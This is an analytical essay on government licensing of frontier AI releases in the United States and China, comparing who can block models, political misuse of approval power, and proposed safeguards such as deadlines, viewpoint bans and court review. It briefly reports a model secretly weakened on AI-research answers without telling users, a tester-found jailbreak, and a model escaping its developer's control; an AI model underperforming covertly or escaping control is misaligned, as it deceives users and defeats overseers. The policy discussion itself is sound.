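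Heath was writing only about the June order, and later events support only half of the theory. The government gained power over access, but it is hard to see what the leading companies gained, since Anthropic lost sales and OpenAI launched late. Heath feared that the government and its partners might keep a new model to themselves, but they did not do so with Fable 5 or GPT-5.6. The theory fits the August framework better, since the largest developers commented on the draft while smaller ones did not know what was in it.

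### Public approval may spread power

The best argument for licensing as a limit on power is that without it, a few executives decide what to release to hundreds of millions of people. OpenAI wrote in its blueprint that no single lab or company should decide how fast AI advances, and that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules. But its plan would let the developer decide on each release, so it only partly follows this principle.

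Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in June. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that he called for compulsory testing by outside experts for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Rozenshtein quotes him as saying that the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of models with unacceptable risks, with protection against political favoritism. The commerce secretary's letter arrived two days after Amodei's essay. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Licensure as Data Governance* makes the broader democratic case that licensing would give citizens a say over how companies use data and AI.

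Fable 5 shows why private control can be a problem. When Anthropic launched the model, it secretly weakened the answers to some questions about AI research. Users saw a notice when the model's other safeguards applied but not when this one did, so they believed they were getting its best work. Ball, who usually opposes regulation, thought this was a question of fairness that politics is well suited to settle. Still, Anthropic reversed the policy within days because users complained, without any official ordering it to.

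Requiring approval spreads the power to release a model but concentrates the power to suppress one. If there are five developers and no license is required, any of them can release a dangerous model alone. Under licensing, a developer also needs an official to agree. But the same official makes suppression easier. Without a license, someone who wants every chatbot to avoid a corruption case has to persuade all five companies, and users can leave the ones that agree. With a license, it may be enough to persuade the official.

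Bullock, Hammond and Krier warn in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025) that advanced AI could either give a state the means to control its citizens or make private groups too capable for the state to restrain. A country worried mainly about reckless companies has good reason to require government approval for each model release, but where the greater worry is a government that punishes its critics, giving it that power adds to the danger.

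### China, the United States and a country without licensing

The table compares China and the United States with a baseline in which developers decide on releases and officials can act only afterward, under ordinary law. Before 2026, the United States was close to this baseline, although a few companies voluntarily let the government test their models.

| | China | United States in 2026 | No-license baseline |
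|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a release? | The CAC, for public chatbots that run on the company's own model | The developer; the Commerce Department by export order; the White House if the developer agrees to a request | The developer |
| Who sees the model first? | The developer, then the CAC's testers | The developer, then federal agencies if the developer joins the review, then trusted partners | The developer and any testers it chooses |
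| Who writes the criteria? | A national committee, with help from large companies; officials add unpublished tests | The National Security Agency and the White House, with comments from leading developers; both sets are secret | Each developer |
| Who can appeal? | The developer, with little chance of success | The developer or a customer, on narrow grounds; nobody, in practice, if the developer agreed to wait | Nobody outside the company, though users can complain or switch |

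The most surprising difference is that a Chinese developer can read the published standard, while an American developer may not keep a copy of the framework it is supposed to follow. But China's criteria cover political opinions, which the American ones do not, as far as anyone knows.

Appeals are weak everywhere, and weakest for users. Legion LegalTech, the Anthropic customer that sued over the June order, told the court that losing access was threatening its business, according to Rasser. Foreign users have even less recourse. *House AI kill switch bill unveiled*, from Rep. Lieu's office, includes a Reuters report that Secretary of State Marco Rubio asked American diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" in US technology. But even without licensing, users have no formal appeal if a developer withdraws or refuses to release a model.

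The table doesn't show how many models each system allows. Some commentators argue that the United States now restricts frontier AI more than China does. Mowshowitz replies that China restricts its models more than the United States did when American models were equally capable. Both claims can be true, because the American government worries mainly about what the most capable models can do, while the CAC checks the answers of much weaker ones.

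China also shows that a state can have strong control over a market with many services. The CAC has accepted more than a thousand, and Graylin and Rosenwasser, in Lawfare, cite China as a country that regulates AI at home without stifling competition. This counts against the idea that approval must leave only a few large companies. But a thousand chatbots that passed the same political test may give a narrower range of answers on a sensitive subject than five chatbots whose developers answer to different people.

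## Which safeguards could keep a license from becoming a political tool?

Deadlines, narrow criteria and quick court review would do the most to stop officials from holding up a model for political reasons. They would do much less about requests from officials that a developer quietly accepts, and officials could get around each safeguard.

### Published criteria and a ban on judging opinions

A statute that lists the dangers that can justify holding back a model makes arbitrary refusals harder, because an official who dislikes a company has to tie any objection to a listed danger. It also reduces self-censorship, because developers know what the testers are looking for. Officials can publish the criteria without revealing the tests. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that export controls on encryption have long worked this way, with public limits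 on key length and classified methods of assessment.

A fixed list leaves out dangers nobody has thought of yet. If lawmakers let the regulator add to the list, officials can also add to it for bad reasons. Even a careful list can include a category broad enough to abuse. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, covers cyberattacks, weapons, automated AI research, loss of control and "harmful manipulation, including large-scale influence operations". An official could argue that a chatbot whose answers turn millions of users against the president fits the last category.

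A ban on judging viewpoint would bar officials from refusing, delaying or attaching conditions to a release because of the opinions a model expresses. But some dangers involve political speech, and a strict ban could keep testers from checking for them. For example, a developer might secretly tune its model to favor one candidate. The ban could allow tests of whether a model can run thousands of fake accounts and forbid tests of what it says about a politician.

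Officials could most easily get around the ban by calling an opinion an error. The 2025 order on "woke AI" already requires federal agencies to buy only "truth-seeking" models. A regulator could similarly call unwelcome answers about the economy inaccurate and ask for a correction.

### Deadlines and written reasons

De Mooy wants a maximum review period, after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power to stop it. Officials would lose most of the leverage they get from delay, and they would find it harder to favor one company because they couldn't keep its rival waiting indefinitely.

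Automatic approval when a regulator misses its deadline probably reduces safety more than any other safeguard. According to Rasser, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has about 30 staff and has received about $30 million in total since 2024. An office of that size could easily fail to finish reviewing a dangerous model in time. Officials could still restrict access through an interface later, but they could not recall published weights. A statute might therefore treat a missed deadline as approval for interface access but as refusal for releasing the weights of the most capable models. Developers of open-weight models would then remain exposed to political pressure.

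An official can also avoid a deadline by declaring the application incomplete, as the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) can. To prevent this, the law could count the time limit from the day of submission and allow only one request for more material.

ARI's blueprint sets the opposite default when the developer and the government disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate. Development or deployment stops until they resolve the dispute. This is the cautious choice if officials are honest, but dishonest officials can stop a model by starting a dispute and have no reason to end it.

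Written reasons make both refusals and conditions easier to challenge. De Mooy would limit officials to five outcomes: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a fixed-length delay to gather evidence, or a restriction under a named legal power. Officials would have to explain each decision in writing, based on published standards. In June, by contrast, officials described the Fable 5 jailbreak to Anthropic only orally. The safety drawbacks of written reasons are small, mainly the staff time they take and the risk of telling attackers too much, which redactions can reduce. But officials can still write a respectable reason for a decision they made on other grounds, and make the real request by phone.

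### Courts that must rule quickly

Under ARI's plan, an emergency order would take effect immediately but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If it did, the order would stay in force while the court considered the case, up to a fixed limit. Because the government would have to start the case, the developer would not have to sue officials whose goodwill it may need for its next model.

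The government would need "substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm". It might have only a few days of test results for a new kind of danger, so a judge could release a dangerous model. The standard is also less demanding than it sounds, because "substantial evidence" in American administrative law usually means what a reasonable person might accept as adequate. A judge could therefore uphold an order that was probably a mistake.

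An official could also rely on classified evidence that the company cannot rebut, or let one order lapse and then issue another about a slightly different flaw. A ban on repeated orders based on the same facts would help prevent the second abuse.

### Independent agencies and outside evaluators

In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026) proposes a commission of perhaps five members and sees a good argument for making it independent of the president. Independence would make it harder for a president to reward friendly companies or punish critical ones. The drawbacks are that five people may decide slowly in an emergency and that voters cannot easily correct a commission that is too lax.

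But Sunstein doubts that Congress can do this after the Supreme Court's ruling on dismissals. The president could publicly promise not to fire members without good cause, but nobody could enforce the promise. The fixed terms that Rasser recommends would have the same weakness. For now, the government's testing center is not independent. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, notes that it has been renamed twice but is still part of Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department.

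Outside evaluators make it harder for an official to invent a danger, because the official has to explain why a second set of tests found nothing. The main safety risk is that evaluators go easy on the developers who pay them. ARI would send the fees through a fund run by the regulator, limit how much of an evaluator's revenue can come from one developer, and require evaluators to rotate. In the final phase of its plan, the developer would choose one evaluator for each risk and the government would assign another.

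These rules protect evaluators from companies but not from the government, which alone would grant and withdraw their accreditation. An evaluator that kept contradicting the regulator would risk losing its accreditation.

### Congress and expiry dates

Regular disclosure would make favoritism easier to detect. De Mooy asks for annual figures on the number of reviews, their length and their outcomes, plus prompt public notice of any restriction. With figures for each developer, Congress could see whether one company always waited longer than its rivals. Disclosure would pose little safety risk if officials kept technical details secret. Officials could evade the requirement by briefing lawmakers in classified sessions or by leaving informal requests out of the count. De Mooy writes that, days after the June order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments.

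The Center for American Progress suggests that Congress might also be able to override a restriction. But the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress cannot cancel an executive decision by its own vote. It has to pass a law, which the president can veto. If every member voted, Democrats in the new Congress would need about 34 Republicans in the House and 12 in the Senate to overcome a veto.

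A better safeguard would reverse the default, so that a restriction ends after, for example, 30 days unless Congress extends it. The president cannot veto inaction by Congress. But a deadlocked Congress would let a justified restriction lapse.

Expiry dates can apply to individual orders or to the whole law. The AI Kill Switch Act before the U.S. House of Representatives sets no end date for shutdown orders, so a company could remain under one long after fixing the problem. Even if an order has an expiry date, an official can get around it by renewing the order. ARI's entire system would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it, following a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. That would stop a bad system from becoming permanent, but it could also end a good one when models are much more dangerous than today's.

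### Four reform packages

The table compares four packages that would limit official power over releases. "No" means that the package does not include the safeguard.

| Safeguard | Center for American Progress | ARI | De Mooy | Rasser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Clear requirements, without details | Risks listed in statute | Published capability triggers | Remedies matched to the danger |
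| Ban on judging viewpoint | No | No | No | No |
| Time limit | Temporary restrictions, no set length | Emergency orders lapse after 72 hours without a court petition | Maximum period, then release | 30-day review; orders lapse if officials miss deadlines |
| Review of decisions | Courts | Courts | Another government authority | Courts |
| Independent agency | No | No | No | Yes |
| Outside evaluators | No | Yes, once enough qualify | No | Yes |
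| Expiry of the system | No | After nine years | If officials keep failing to report | Yes, unless Congress renews it |

The most surprising gap is the lack of a ban on judging a model's viewpoint. The Center for American Progress worries about secret demands concerning a model's content, but it proposes disclosure and review rather than a ban. Its proposal is stronger than the others in one respect, because its limits would apply "regardless of the authority used", so officials could not avoid them by sending an export-control letter instead.

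*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, also from ARI, sets out six minimum conditions for any federal law. Developers could not write the safety standards alone, and the standards would be mandatory. Models would have to pass an evaluation before release, and independent examiners would check that developers complied. The law would need a fair, defined procedure for restricting or pausing a model, and it could override state laws only narrowly. Most of these conditions are meant to make the regulator strong enough to control developers, and only the required procedure does much to limit the regulator's own power.

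De Mooy's five questions are useful for testing an existing system: what makes a model subject to review, how long a review can last, who gets early access, how a developer can contest a decision, and what the public will learn. Judging by what is publicly known about the August framework, outsiders cannot fully answer any of them. For instance, roughly 100 organizations had early access by August, but nobody had published the criteria for choosing them.

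Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain both the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. This would help address secret decisions, provided the audits cover the officials as well as the developers.

### Alternatives that need less approval power

Liability lets people sue a developer for harm, and no official has to approve anything first. Dean Ball doubts that it suits AI. In Hyperdimensional's *Where We Are Headed, Part II*, he asks whether a man who found a spring whose water made people intelligent should be liable for everything they did with their intelligence. Ball also gives the example of a start-up that builds a sales agent on a frontier model and sells it to another company. If the agent cheated a customer, a court would have to divide the blame among three firms.

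Lawsuits also come after the harm, when a company may be unable to pay for it. They can be political too, since a president could sue a developer over a chatbot's answer, as Trump sued Paramount over an interview.

Transparency duties give officials information without letting them block a launch. In *Radical Optionality*, Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI recommend reporting requirements, powers to gather information and protection for whistleblowers. Governments could build expertise this way without creating large barriers to innovation. Audits would check what companies report. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes standard levels of assurance so readers know how much a given audit can prove, but says this will require many more auditors and credible oversight of them.

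Someone outside the company must also be able to act on an audit's results. Görgen (2026) notes in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that the September accord gives no public authority that role. Even an accurate audit may come too late if the dangerous model it describes is already on sale.

Approved private evaluators, rather than officials, could decide whether a model is released. The July version of the FRONTIER Act does not go that far. Sexton notes that evaluators would have to report an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours, but the Secretary of Commerce would decide what to do. Nobody would have to judge before launch whether a model should be blocked, so a warning could come after the release. Another option is an industry regulator like FINRA, a private body that oversees American stockbrokers under government supervision. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*,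 from the Council on Foreign Relations, suggested in July that the industry and the administration could soon agree on one. Such a regulator would probably shift power toward the largest developers.

A government could also have authority to act only when officials show a defined danger, so most releases would give them no leverage. This safeguard is the most open to the objection that the government would act too late. *Congress moves at tech pace* observes that the July FRONTIER Act would let the government see a lot but act only on large events. For example, a developer would have to report a model that escaped its control even if the model did no harm, but officials could use the emergency power only if there were an imminent catastrophic risk. The model might already have attacked a hospital before they could prove that risk.

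Compulsory testing before release would reduce the risk of political misuse if officials could block a model only when the test showed a listed danger. This seems better than full licensing for models available only through an interface, since officials could also act on later evidence. It is riskier for open-weight models, because their weights could not be recalled if the test had missed a danger.

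### A model that criticizes the president

Suppose a developer has finished a chatbot that it expects to earn $30 million a week. When users ask about the president, the chatbot says that a claim the president often makes about crime is false. An adviser wants that answer changed before an election. Government testers have also found a jailbreak that gets the model to write code exploiting an old software flaw, though several models already on sale can write the same code.

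In a discretionary system, officials tell the developer they are worried about the jailbreak and need more time. The developer fixes it within a week, and the officials ask for another round of tests. In the fourth week, someone mentions on a call that the model seems careless with facts about the president. The developer spends $5 million on retraining, and officials soon approve the model. The public record includes only the security flaw that officials found and the developer's fix.

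With all the safeguards in place, the adviser has a much harder time. The published criteria cover only hacking abilities that attackers cannot easily get elsewhere, and the outside evaluators report that the model adds no such abilities. A refusal would need a signed explanation of why the evaluators are wrong. The deadline rules out endless testing, and the ban on judging viewpoint makes the remark on the phone unlawful. If officials issue an emergency order anyway, they have 72 hours to ask a judge to extend it.

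The safeguards could still fail if the jailbreak were serious and worked only on this model. Officials would then have both a lawful and a political reason for delay, and a judge could hardly tell which one they had acted on. Frontier models often have real flaws, so this situation is not rare.

The developer might also give in before anyone issues an order. If the court has 14 days to rule, an emergency order could last 17 days in all and cost the company about $73 million in sales. Changing the answers costs $5 million, so a company that cares only about money would refuse only if it put the chance of such an order below about 7 percent. In the discretionary system, where it might face an eight-week delay costing $240 million, that threshold falls to about 2 percent. The safeguards cut the cost of a delay by more than two-thirds and make one less likely, but the remaining threat may still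 be enough to make a company change its model's answers when the change costs little.

To help reveal changes made to a model during review, the law could require officials to log every contact with the developer and outside evaluators to ask the submitted and released versions the same political questions. The evaluators would publish any large differences, which could not affect approval. None of the four packages includes this comparison. It would miss anything the developer had softened before submitting the model, but it would make a deal between officials and the developer during the review much harder to hide.

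### Whether anyone would enforce the safeguards

Skeptics can reply that China's licensing law already contains several of these safeguards, but does not bind the CAC as long as the agency's procedure counts as a filing rather than a license. Safeguards in the United States could also fail if judges accepted every national security claim and Congress never asked for missing reports. They would be hard to pass, too. Londoño (2026) notes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any AI law will have to survive a presidential veto.

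This objection is strongest against safeguards that work only if someone acts, such as a judge who rejects an official's explanation or a committee that calls a hearing, and weaker against automatic ones. When a review deadline passes or an order expires, the developer may launch, and officials who want to stop the launch have to take a new and visible step.

But the developer still has to be willing to launch against officials' wishes. It also needs a court that will protect it if officials retaliate under another law, for instance by canceling its government contracts. American courts have given that protection in some cases, including ABC's, though often slowly. In a country whose courts never rule against the government on such matters, even a license with every safeguard would leave the developer dependent on officials' goodwill.
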